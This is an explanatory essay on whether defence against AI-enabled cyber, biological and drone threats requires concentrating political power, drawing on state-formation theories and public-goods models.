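# Does Defending Against AI-Enabled Threats Concentrate Political Power?

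## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is making several kinds of attack cheaper, more effective or available to more people. Such attacks are called *AI-enabled threats*, and discussion of them focuses mainly on cyberattacks, attacks with engineered pathogens, and drone attacks. Writers on AI disagree about whether defending against these threats requires concentrating political power. Some think that only a strong central authority could provide the defense. Others think that many separate bodies, from software firms to city health departments, could share the work. The disagreement is much older than computers, since rulers have long justified their power by pointing to outside enemies.

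### A town and its wall

Suppose raiders begin attacking a town of three thousand people, and the townspeople agree that they want a wall. A wall is a form of *collective defence*, which means protection that a group provides for all its members. It protects every household, including those that didn't help build it. Militias, disease surveillance and shared software patches are also forms of collective defence. The town must still decide who pays for the wall, who commands its guards, and who keeps the key to the gate.

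The town could tax every household, elect a captain for one season at a time, and fit the gate with three locks whose keys go to three different wardens. Or a rich landowner could offer to pay for everything with the rents from his estates, if his own men guard the wall and he holds the only key. The wall would be the same against raiders, but the town would be governed very differently. The landowner could lock people in as easily as out, and because he pays the guards himself, he would never have to ask the town for money.

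Defending against AI-enabled threats may involve stockpiling vaccines, placing radars and interceptors around a city, or continually repairing software flaws. It may also involve the power to cut a company off the internet, close a laboratory or ground every aircraft in a region. The question is whether effective defence requires one person or a small group to control the money, the command and these powers, or whether a society can divide them and still be safe.

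### What AI changes

The change is clearest in cyberattack. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report*, to which over a hundred experts contributed, that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks of many stages. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results from a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every attempt at this range, but the two OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help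 in every completed run.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result does not measure what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. But a company can enforce safeguards only on models it runs itself. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model, remove its safeguards and use it without oversight. AISI has also found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap holds, anyone with enough hardware will be able to do by about the middle of 2027 what only closed models can do in December 2026.

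It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders gain more, because the same search for flaws helps both. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026, and that experts had still seen no matching rise in attacks. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects that rise to come. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an earlier argument by Dave Chismon, also of the NCSC, that attackers can use AI more freely for now. An attacker's program gets a clear signal because a break-in either works or fails. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a human has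 to weigh each step.

The NCSC's annual report nonetheless predicted that the "structural advantage" would stay with defenders, who own their systems and can change them, though they would have to invest to realise it. The two views are compatible if Chismon's describes the present and the annual report describes what disciplined defenders could achieve. Under both, the outcome depends on how well a great many organisations look after their own networks.

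The evidence on biological attacks is more mixed, because an attacker needs materials and practical skill as well as knowledge, and AI helps most obviously with knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could consult large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) got over 17% of a set of difficult computer-based biology tasks right, compared with about 5% for novices without them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet, though the AI users tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Because so few participants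 finished, the margin of error is wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

It is also a trial of models from the summer of 2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Lack of manual skill was therefore only part of what held the novices back, and repeating the trial with current models could well produce a different result. In a survey of more than a hundred national security experts, cited by Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

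Who AI helps matters as much as how much it helps. Bettelheim and Owens also report that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons work. The company took these as evidence of research efforts linked to "state actors of concern", not of an imminent threat. Bengio and colleagues describe an open debate about whether AI mostly makes existing experts more efficient or brings in people with little prior knowledge. If it mostly helps experts, the defender faces a familiar kind of enemy, a few hostile governments with laboratories, but if it brings in novices, the enemy could be almost anyone, and the case for watching everyone becomes much stronger.

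Armies already use drones in daily combat. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones, and that AI is making them faster and more capable. On 2 December 2026, Russian forces struck Kyiv with drones that have autonomous guidance systems. Russia now has drones that navigate without satellite signals, and some designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. These advances remove weaknesses that defenders used to exploit, because jamming satellite signals doesn't stop a drone that navigates without them, and a few people can launch as many drones as they can buy if the drones need no pilots. But these drones belong to two large armies, so they are better evidence of what the technology can do than of how soon a small group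 could field it.

### Two answers

One answer is that defence against cheap weapons that can kill many people needs a central power. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, says that AI help no better than a human's could bring biological, chemical and cyber weapons within reach of non-state groups. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if nobody can defend against such weapons, someone must stop them from spreading, and that only an authority that obtains the most capable AI first could take offensive capabilities away from everyone else.

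The opposite answer is that defence can be distributed. Companies, cities and laboratories would each use AI to harden what they own, so that a cheap attack would meet prepared targets wherever it landed. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the underlying hope that a decisive shift toward defence in key fields would make the world less dependent on global agreements that are hard to reach. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* identifies the best-known version as Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, a programme for speeding up defensive technologies that do not give central authorities more power.

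Both answers depend on the *offence-defence balance*: how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. If the raiders spend 10 silver coins on longer ladders and the town must spend 200 to raise its wall, the ratio is 20 to 1 and attack has the advantage. If somebody in the town then realises that watchmen with forked poles can push the ladders over, at a cost of 5 coins, the ratio drops to 1 to 2 and defence has the advantage, even though the ladders haven't changed. The balance depends on both the weapon and the best known defence against it, so a judgement that some field "favours attack" can become outdated.

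The number of targets matters too. A defender must secure every weak point, while an attacker needs only one, which *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls the "many-to-one" problem. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* gives the example that starting two pandemics at once costs far less than preparing for several. The post also claims that spending on defence must grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while spending on attack grows only linearly. The many-to-one problem alone doesn't explain exponential growth, since guarding four gates costs about four times as much as guarding one. Exponential growth would need some further cause, but even proportional growth can make defence ruinously expensive when there are millions of targets.

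Even a very unfavourable ratio doesn't settle who should organise the defence. If defenders must spend twenty coins for every one the enemy spends, a hundred households could split the bill or one king could pay it. The choice also depends on how contributions combine, since the strength of a defence may depend on the smallest contribution, the total, or the largest. Anyone arguing for a central power must also show that no affordable defence exists, so that someone must prevent attacks before they begin, and that prevention should be done by one authority rather than by several that watch each other.

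### Size, layers and unchecked power

"Central power" can refer to several things that can vary separately. A *polity* is any self-governing political unit, from a village to an empire. Its *scale* is the size of its population and territory. Its *hierarchy* is the number of levels of authority it has. *Concentration of power* is the extent to which decisions rest with one person or a few people whom nobody else can check.

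Power can be much more concentrated in a small polity with little hierarchy than in a large one with many levels of government, as two invented examples show. Averland has four million people and five levels of government: ward, town, county, province and national assembly. The assembly elects a military commander for one year, a separate treasury board pays the troops, and the courts can remove the commander or the board. Tarn is a mountain valley with eight hundred inhabitants and one chief, who leads the fighters, stores the grain and judges every quarrel. There is no level of government between the chief and the households, and nobody in the valley can overrule him.

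*Centralization* is the transfer of decisions, money or force from many bodies to one. If Averland's provinces hand their anti-drone units to a national agency, they centralize force. Whether power also becomes more concentrated depends especially on whether the assembly can still cut the agency's budget and the courts can still dismiss its director. Ten valleys like Tarn might instead form a *confederacy*, an alliance whose members keep their own governments but decide some matters together, usually defence. No single ruler would command the whole alliance, but everyone in it would still live under a chief whom nobody could remove. Defence can therefore be distributed among polities without making the people inside them any freer.

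Much of the evidence offered about political power is about the size of states. If wars tended to leave behind larger states, those states might also have more hierarchy, since large populations are hard to run from one office. But the fear about AI is of unchecked rule. Connecting the two requires looking at who controlled the larger states, and a long wall or a big army is poor evidence of that.

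### What the past can show

A single well-documented historical case can refute a claim of impossibility. If a league of towns kept out a stronger enemy for a century without a common ruler, then people can sometimes defend themselves without one. Several cases can show more, because their conditions can be compared: how fast the enemy moved, whether members could see each other's contributions, where the money came from, and what happened to a member that refused to pay. The useful result is knowing under which conditions people managed to share the defence, and under which they failed or handed it to a ruler.

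Historical records cannot supply the cost of making a weapon that has never existed, such as an AI-designed pathogen, or the cost of stopping one. Those figures have to come from present-day measurement, such as AISI's cyber ranges and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and they go out of date within months.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about the historical comparison. When a badly organised town fell, its neighbours usually survived to record the failure and could learn from it. A pathogen that spread worldwide might leave no such neighbours, so a method of defence that worked nine times in ten would be far less adequate than it was for walls. Past rulers also needed large numbers of people to build and man their walls, which gave those people bargaining power. A defence that consists mainly of software and machines may need very few people. This second difference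 is a problem for both sides of the debate, because it weakens the inference that shared defence will go on protecting shared power and also makes a central defender more dangerous than most of its predecessors.

The evidence comes from theories of how states form, formal models of shared defence, excavated fortifications, global databases of past societies, and written history. It also comes from the defences that governments, companies and volunteers are now building against cyber, biological and drone attacks.

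## Theories that war and public works create central rule

For most of human history, people lived in bands and villages with no outside authority over them. In several of the best-known theories of why that ended, the main cause is war or a large project that no household could manage alone. Most of these theories are about conquest, whereas walls and vaccines are means of defence. This section therefore looks for any step in each theory at which the need for defence puts someone in charge.

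### Losers with nowhere to go

Carneiro (1970) proposed the most influential of the war theories in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, which compares two parts of South America. In the Amazon basin, villages were at least 10 or 15 miles apart even in the denser areas, and were surrounded by forest suitable for gardens. They often fought for revenge, women and prestige. But a beaten village could move elsewhere in the forest and live about as well as before, so war scattered people and kept their villages independent.

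On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in about 78 short, narrow valleys, each with mountains behind it, the sea in front and desert on both sides. Villages multiplied until they filled the good land, then began to fight over it. Defeated villagers could not move elsewhere, so those the victors allowed to stay paid tribute or came under their rule. The strongest villages became chiefdoms (groups of villages under one permanent chief), the strongest chiefdom took the whole valley, and valleys conquered one another until the Incas ruled all of Peru. Carneiro called the barrier around the farmland *circumscription*. He added that unusually rich land or a ring of other villages could also hold people in place. He admitted that he had inferred the Peruvian sequence.

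Defence plays almost no part in this chain, since central rule spreads because victors can keep control of the people they defeat. The theory also explains scale and hierarchy better than concentration of power. Carneiro defined a state as a government over many communities that can tax, conscript and enforce laws, so Averland, with its elected assembly and removable commander, would qualify as easily as a despotism.

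### The commander who stays on

By 1998 Carneiro had changed his mind about how the first chiefdoms arose. In *The Circumscription Theory*, Carneiro (2012) restates the newer account, in which an alliance of villages first picks a war leader. Such leaders usually had almost unlimited power over their warriors, including the power of life and death, and lost nearly all of it when the fighting stopped. As wars became more frequent, the allies stayed on a war footing much of the time. The leader used his powers repeatedly, and the warriors who had done well under him became personally loyal. They helped him overcome any resistance to his keeping those powers in peacetime, and his son probably inherited them.

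In an earlier statement of the model, quoted in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State* (Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev, 2016), the villages form alliances to protect themselves from attack. The need for protection explains the alliance and the temporary command, but not why the command becomes permanent. That requires a body of fighters who owe their rewards to the leader rather than to the villages. The landowner who offered to pay for the town wall if his own men could guard it was asking for such a force.

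The direct evidence for this sequence is thin. Carneiro says that sources document it for parts of northern Venezuela and Guyana in the sixteenth century. But the details he gives are about the ordeals by which villages there chose their chiefs, such as lying in a hammock full of stinging ants. These show how a man came to lead one village, not how he came to rule several. In *Answers to Critiques*, Carneiro (2012) calls the new account "tentative and provisional". He names three formidable war leaders there as the right type of man, but each remained chief of a single village.

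Zinkina and colleagues offer better support for the revision by showing how badly the original version fits simple societies. They counted the levels of authority above the local community in 166 societies, using databases of ethnographic reports. Of the 72 societies with no such levels, only one fought to subjugate people or territory, while 42 fought for plunder. Of the 11 with four levels, nine fought to subjugate. The researchers conclude that conquest is more a result of chiefdoms and states than a cause of them.

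The table doesn't fully support that conclusion. A village that conquered its neighbour and kept it would no longer count as independent, so conquering villages would be rare in the data even if some of them founded the first chiefdoms. Highland New Guinea is stronger evidence for it. People have farmed there for five or six thousand years, living close together and often at war, and no chiefdom seems to have formed. The figures do establish that independent villages mostly feared raiders, and a village can join an alliance against raiders without anyone intending to build a state.

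### What the critics left standing

Carneiro's 2012 article drew 22 sets of comments. In one, *The Formation of Political Hierarchies and the Loss of Autonomy*, Marcus (2012) agreed that war mattered but doubted that crowding caused it. She preferred "competitive interaction", or rivalry between chiefs, which archaeologists often find where population was still low. She also gave fear of attack a larger role than Carneiro did. When people leave good soil and water for a hilltop and build walls there, safety is probably their main concern.

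Her main case is the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico, where three chiefly centres competed. Around 500 BC the leaders of one centre moved 2,000 followers to the top of a 400-metre mountain, Monte Albán, and began building three kilometres of wall. Nearly a third of the valley's people soon lived there. A rival centre, Tilcajete, doubled its population in response. After Monte Albán attacked in 330 BC and burned some of its main buildings, Tilcajete doubled its population again, moved its public buildings to a ridge and built walls. Monte Albán destroyed it in a second attack three hundred years later, and a single Zapotec state emerged from this and other victories. People on both sides had gathered behind walls out of fear, under leaders who already ruled them, but the valley came under one government only through conquest.

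Carneiro conceded that wars of conquest can begin before land runs short, and that crowding merely adds to the impetus. He had already conceded that circumscription speeds up state formation but isn't essential to it. Other critics pointed to Caral, a chiefdom on the Peruvian coast some four thousand years old, where the archaeologist Jonathan Haas found no trace of war. Carneiro answered that the evidence might have eroded or might lie under sand, and that he was not yet convinced. He himself raised the case of the Apa Tani valley in north-eastern India. The valley is completely ringed by mountains and was densely populated, with about 7,000 people in one village, yet its villages were independent of one another. He suggested that the valley might once have had a chiefdom that later broke up, but he called this "merely a hopeful speculation" and accepted the case as an exception to what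 he would have expected.

After these concessions, Carneiro's remaining firm claim is that no chiefdom or state has arisen without war. But by his own account nearly every independent village had also fought wars, so a history of war does little to explain why states arose in some places and not others.

He also argued that a society facing a powerful enemy could not defend itself "with everyone a private and no one an officer". That is plausible, but it supports hierarchy only during an attack. The war leaders he described lost their powers when the fighting ended, which shows that societies have had military commanders without having rulers.

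### The bill for protection

Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, argues that European states grew out of the need to pay for war. A lord who fights his rivals needs men, weapons, food and money, so he needs people who can collect taxes, keep accounts and punish those who refuse to pay. These people also help him disarm other lords inside his territory, which makes later taxes easier to collect. He also borrows from merchants and bankers, and protects their interests in return. The lords don't set out to build states, but the tax offices, courts and police forces they create to pay for wars tend to remain, because wartime taxes rarely fall back to their old level. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income.

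Tilly compared governments to protection rackets. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. He argued that governments often do this, either by provoking or inventing foreign dangers or by sending out soldiers and tax collectors who are themselves the greatest danger their subjects face. Tilly considered a protector legitimate if it had little control over whether the danger appeared, especially if it charged no more than its competitors.

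He borrowed an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince needs 50 million pounds to keep off foreign enemies and control his subjects, but he collects 75 million. The extra 25 million is tribute. The size of the tribute depends on who owns the government, even if the army is the same. Citizens who controlled the government would want protection at cost. A monarch would want the largest possible surplus, and a junta of managers would also raise their own wages.

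In Tilly's theory, the expense of defence can lead a state to build a central apparatus even if it conquers no one. He notes that new fortress designs soon cancelled the advantage that artillery had given attackers, but the fortresses cost so much that they favoured states with more taxpayers.

The expense of war can also spread power. When ordinary people vigorously resisted taxes and conscription, rulers conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. This bargaining weakens if the ruler has *external revenue*, which is income raised without broadly taxing his own population. Denmark, for instance, could collect customs from ships passing in and out of the Baltic. Tilly acknowledged that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name", but later scholars have tested the argument on European data.

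### Whoever holds the headgate

Karl Wittfogel, a German-American historian, proposed in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that managing water could create central rule, as others thought war had. Farmers in a dry region want canals and dams too large for one village to build, so they have to work together and, in his view, accept a directing authority. The officials who plan the works and allocate the water become the core of a state, and control of the water makes its ruler a despot. Because flood control is a form of collective defence, this is the closest of the older theories to the claim that protection itself requires central rule.

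Wittfogel's theory does not explain how states began. Carneiro pointed out that states existed well before large-scale irrigation in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico, three of Wittfogel's own examples. In China, existing states may even have created the irrigation systems, using their armies to dig the canals.

The anthropologist Stephen Lansing raised a different objection in *Priests and Programmers* (1991), which describes Balinese rice farmers who share rivers running down steep slopes. Their local associations, called *subaks*, agree on planting dates and turns at the water through a network of temples, with no state irrigation office in charge. Farmers upstream could take more than their share of the water, but they need the farmers downstream to leave fields fallow at the same time as they do, because otherwise pests move from one field to the next. The Dutch water boards are another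 well-known case of shared control.

Yet Wittfogel seems to have been right that irrigation and autocracy go together. *Irrigation and Autocracy* (Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender, 2017) found that countries whose farming depended on irrigation are about six points less democratic today, on a 21-point scale, than countries whose farms relied on rain. Autocrats may be better at building canals, which would produce the same pattern, so the study used irrigation potential instead of actual canals. An earlier working paper (Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender, 2012) defines this as the share of a country's farmland where soil and climate would let irrigation more than double the yield. Egypt scores 1 and Britain 0. The link survived when they allowed for oil, income and colonial history.

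Their explanation, however, does not depend on Wittfogel's managers. Landed families could monopolise the water, and therefore the land, by guarding only the stretch of canal nearest the source. Landlords and tax collectors could also estimate a plot's harvest from the water it received, so farmers found it hard to hide what they grew, and rulers had less reason to offer them a say in government in return for revenue. Bentzen and colleagues accept that farmers can run irrigation themselves, but consider such arrangements unstable and easy for an elite to seize. The Balinese case suggests that they might survive when the people at the bottom of the canal have something to bargain with.

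### Rule that spreads without being better

Central rule could have spread even if it didn't serve people well, although all these theories can seem to imply that it did. Imagine twenty valleys, nineteen that govern themselves and one under a chief who takes half of every harvest. Nobody would choose to live under the chief. But if he keeps each valley he defeats and uses its men against the next, while the free valleys only defend themselves, he may end up ruling all twenty. A later visitor would see central rule everywhere and might mistake it for the better system.

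Carneiro argued that natural selection favoured chiefdoms because their size gave them an advantage over independent villages. Tilly likewise held that any European state that neglected war was likely to disappear. Peter Turchin and colleagues have since tested a related theory statistically. A chiefdom's neighbours may defend themselves against conquest by copying the chief's methods or by forming alliances, as the Greek city-states did. Carneiro thought that broken terrain helped prevent any one of those cities from conquering the rest. Their shifting alliances also kept a rough balance for centuries.

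### A defence that conquers nobody

If a country organises its defences against AI-enabled attack without gaining land or subjects, Carneiro's 1970 theory gives no reason to expect a new ruler, because the theory depends on subjecting a defeated people. The selection argument is also much weaker here, since a criminal group that breaks into a hospital's network doesn't go on to govern the hospital. Something like absorption could still happen in business if firms that cannot afford good security sell themselves to firms that can.

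His later theory is more worrying. In it, the war leader kept his powers permanently because peace never lasted long enough for them to lapse, and cyberattacks never stop. If an official can cut companies off the internet for as long as an emergency lasts, that power may never expire. A warning sign, on this theory, would be one commander serving repeatedly with a staff whose pay and careers depend on him.

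In Tilly's theory, the outcome depends on how much defence costs and who pays for it. Software patches that each organisation can install cheaply would create little new state apparatus, while a standing force of radars and interceptors would create a great deal. He also observed that where protection prevailed over war making, as in Venice and Holland, oligarchies of the protected classes tended to dominate politics. A modern equivalent might be a defence designed around the needs of the largest technology companies. His definition of a racketeer might also fit some AI developers, which could sell both a model able to break into networks and a service that guards against such models. How well it fits depends on how much control the developer has over the attacks, since it has some control over the models it runs itself but none over a rival's open-weight model.

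The irrigation evidence suggests that a defence's effect on political power may depend on its physical layout. Whoever controls a single vaccine factory or a single channel for software updates can withhold protection from opponents, much as whoever controls an irrigation headgate can withhold water. Thousands of organisations that each repair their own systems have no such single point of control, although they may all depend on the same few AI models to do the repairs.

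People's ability to leave matters as much now as it did in Peru. An Amazonian village that moved deeper into the forest escaped both its enemy and any would-be ruler. With AI-enabled threats, escaping an attacker and escaping a protector are separate problems. A firm can't escape cyberattack without going offline, and distance is a poor defence against a pathogen that spreads between people. Drones have a limited range, so families can leave a city under attack, but they lose their homes and jobs. Leaving a protector is often easier. A firm can change its security supplier or move its data to another country, and people can emigrate, though much less easily. As long as several protectors compete, each has some reason to keep its price and demands down. A worldwide authority that removed everyone else's offensive capabilities, as the post on LessWrong proposed, would leave no alternative protector.

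## Models of when defence needs a centre

Carneiro, Tilly and Wittfogel drew their theories from history. Economists have studied the same problem with small mathematical models, which leave out most of what is interesting about real societies but make it clear which assumption produces which result. Some models are about whether separate groups will contribute enough to a shared defence. Others are about how large a polity has to be to defend itself cheaply, or whether the people who provide protection will exploit those they protect.

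### Five communities behind one dike

If five communities on a low-lying island each maintain the dike along their own stretch of coast, the sea comes in where the dike is lowest and floods everyone. The island's protection therefore equals the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, used dikes like these as the main example against economists' usual assumption that a group's protection is the sum of its members' contributions.

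Hirshleifer called this the *weakest-link* rule. If x₁ to x₅ are the five contributions, protection is min(x₁, …, x₅). A militia is closer to the *summed* rule, x₁ + … + x₅, since every extra fighter adds something whichever village he comes from. Under the *best-shot* rule, only the largest contribution counts, so protection is max(x₁, …, x₅). Several missile batteries firing at one incoming missile approximate this rule, because the city survives if the best of them hits.

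Suppose four of the communities contribute 10 units each and the fifth contributes 2, for a total of 42. Protection is then 2 under the weakest-link rule, 42 under the summed rule and 10 under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule 32 units are wasted, because the extra 8 units of height on each of four dikes add no protection. Under the best-shot rule 32 are also wasted, because a single contribution of 10 would have provided the same protection.

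The rules also differ in how strong an incentive they give a community to *free-ride*, which means to enjoy a shared defence without paying for it. Suppose a unit of effort costs 3 coins and each unit of protection is worth 1 coin to each community. Under the summed rule, one more unit of effort brings the island 5 coins, but the community that pays for it gets only 1, so nobody contributes, even though the island would gain 2 coins overall.

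Under the weakest-link rule, a unit of protection isn't worth buying at those values, because all five dikes must rise together at a cost of 15 coins. Suppose instead that each unit is worth 4 coins to each community. Raising every dike by one unit then costs the island 15 coins and brings it 20, while each community pays 3 and gains 4, so each has the same reason to build as the island as a whole. If the others build, a community that holds back saves 3 coins but loses protection worth 4, because its own dike becomes the lowest and nobody gets the extra protection. The remaining difficulty is trust, since a community that builds while another doesn't wastes 3 coins. All five dikes could therefore stay low simply because each community doubts that the others will build.

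At the same prices, the best-shot rule produces the worst free-riding. A community that builds alone pays 3 coins and gains 4, but it would gain the same 4 for free if another community built instead. Each therefore has a reason to wait, and if they all wait, nobody builds. Under the summed rule, every community would contribute regardless of what the others did.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions on people who contributed one after another. The results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules. Hirshleifer also thought the weakest-link rule explained why people often behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty.

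Each rule has a usual remedy. On the island, the four communities with high dikes could each give the fifth 2 units, which would raise its dike from 2 to 10 and multiply everyone's protection by five. If the fifth community can afford a proper dike but won't build one, the others need a minimum height, an inspector and a penalty. Under the summed rule, the remedy is a common fund. A unit costs 3 coins and is worth 1 coin to each community. If all five split the cost, each pays 0.6 coins, so all five would vote for it, but somebody must then collect the money. Under the best-shot rule, it makes sense for one capable provider to do the work while the others help to pay.

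The best-shot rule is thus the strongest argument for centralizing a defence, but it centralizes only the work. The provider could be a contractor whom the five communities jointly hire and can replace. Even enforcement doesn't always need a superior authority. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) examines cooperation between countries with no common government, including "weaker-link" cases, in which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. In those cases, countries can set up arrangements that leave them better off and that each has its own reasons to keep.

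### Members who differ

The weakest-link rule looks less favourable when the members are unequal. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the effort of many programmers and administrators. In the model, each party has its own cost of effort and stake in the system. More effort makes failure less likely, but with diminishing returns.

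With these diminishing returns, the party with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work under the summed rule, and the rest free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the least to gain per unit of cost sets the level for everybody, since nobody has a reason to exceed it.

Adding members therefore tends to strengthen a summed defence, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the work with very little effort. It tends to weaken a weakest-link defence, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone who finds the work very hard. Carelessness also becomes a greater risk to a weakest-link defence as the group grows. If each organisation has a 1% chance of neglecting its part, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% in a group of ten and 63% in a group of a hundred.

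Varian's results also indicate that the remedy for too little effort in a weakest-link group is aid rather than punishment. If all members are alike, voluntary effort reaches the best possible level, however many members there are. If their costs differ, effort falls to what suits the member with the highest cost, whereas the best level depends on the average cost. The shortfall comes from members with high costs, which aid reduces and punishment does not.

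Varian considered legal liability as a remedy for cases where members could do better but don't. Making one party compensate the others in full for any failure works under the summed rule, because only the party that can do the work most cheaply needs to act. It fails under the weakest-link rule, where everybody must act, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to look after its own part. A court should instead define a level of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it. Members then also know what to expect from one another, which eases the problem of trust. This remedy requires somebody to write the standard and somebody to judge breaches, but these can be different bodies, and neither needs to command any guards.

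Varian then added an attacker. The outcome now depends on each side's cost of effort divided by what it stands to gain. If that ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the ratio is lower for the attacker, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. So a defender who must spend twenty coins to cancel one of the attacker's could still deter an attack if it has more than twenty times as much at stake as the attacker and can afford the expense.

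### How large a polity defence calls for

The models so far take the number of communities as given. Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, tried to explain it. A larger country can spread the cost of government and defence over more taxpayers, but its people also differ more in what they want from government, so more of them live with policies they dislike.

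A simplified version shows how the two effects balance. Suppose that a polity must spend a fixed amount D on defence whatever its size. With n members, each pays D/n. Disagreement costs each member hn, where h measures how fast quarrels grow with size. The total burden on each member is

D/n + hn.

One more member lowers the first term by about D/n² and raises the second by h. The burden is smallest when these two changes are equal, which gives a best size of n = √(D/h). If h is 1 and D is 100, the best size is 10, and each member bears 10 for defence and 10 for disagreement. If a more dangerous enemy then quadruples D to 400, the best size doubles to 20. Each member bears 40 at that size, compared with 50 if the polity stays at 10 members.

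In the full model, people live along a line and prefer a government close to them in both place and opinion. When people from different countries meet, they may come into conflict over something of value, and the country that spends more on arms gets the larger share. If K is the cost of running a government, g is how much people mind being far from it, p is the chance of conflict and e is the amount at stake, the size of countries is √(2K/(g − pe)). Danger makes countries larger because people will put up with more disagreement in return for cheaper defence. When danger recedes, countries break up, and since small countries pay more per head for defence, people may save less from peace than they had hoped. *War, peace, and the size of countries* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2005) adds that clearer international property rights can also lead to smaller countries and more local conflicts.

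None of this predicts that power will be more concentrated. In the 2000 model, citizens choose both the government and the defence budget by majority vote, so the larger countries are democracies by assumption. Spolaore and Alesina's *Conflict, Defense Spending, and the Number of Nations*, a later version of the paper, also covers dictatorships and again finds that countries break up when conflict becomes less likely. Unchecked power may itself make countries larger. Spolaore's *National Borders, Conflict and Peace* (2010) explains that dictators tend to build larger countries than voters would choose, because they can ignore what most of their subjects want. A large state in a dangerous region may therefore be large because of the danger, because a dictator rules it, or both.

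Groups can also share the cost of defence without merging. Spolaore compares the options for two populations that face a third. Each pair of neighbours divides the territory between them in proportion to their arms. The table shows the results when each of the three territories is worth 36 units. "Left over" is what a population has after paying for its arms.

| Arrangement between the two | Arms, each | Land held, each | Left over, each | Rival's arms |
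|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 18 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Promise not to attack each other | 8 | 30 | 22 | 16 |
| Military alliance | 4 | 30 | 26 | 16 |
| Full political union | 9 | 36 | 27 | 18 |

An alliance gives each population 8 of the 9 units it could gain from a union. If alliances were impossible, the two would be willing to unite as long as each lost less than 9 units from living under a common government. Once they can form an alliance, union is worthwhile only if that loss is below 1 unit. If the members of a union spend resources fighting over its policy, the loss from their disagreement rises by half.

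Spolaore assumes that the allies keep their promises, but real allies worry that they won't. The allies in the table also free-ride. Each ignores the benefit that its arms bring to the other, so together they field 8 units against the rival's 16 and lose two-thirds of the disputed land. They accept this because arms cost more than the land is worth to them. If defeat meant destruction and not just a smaller territory, the union's heavier arms would be much more valuable.

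### Protectors who prey

All these models assume that whoever holds the arms will use them only against outsiders. So does the simplest account of government as a bargain, in which subjects pay taxes and a ruler protects them in return. Boix (2014), in *State building in historical perspective*, points out that once the ruler has a monopoly of force, he has little or no reason to keep his side of the bargain.

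The American economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that greed might restrain a ruler. Roving bandits take everything they find, so farmers who expect them plant very little. A *stationary bandit* settles in one place, keeps other bandits out and robs the same farmers every year. Suppose a village grows 100 sacks of grain a year as long as it can keep 60. After three years, a bandit who takes 40 each year has more than one who took all 100 in the first year and then found the fields empty. The stationary bandit also has a reason to keep order and repair roads, since his share grows with the harvest. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1910s and 1920s who subdued his rivals and took control of large territories. The restraint lasts only while the ruler feels secure, because one who expects to fall within months has the same reasons as a roving bandit to take everything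 now.

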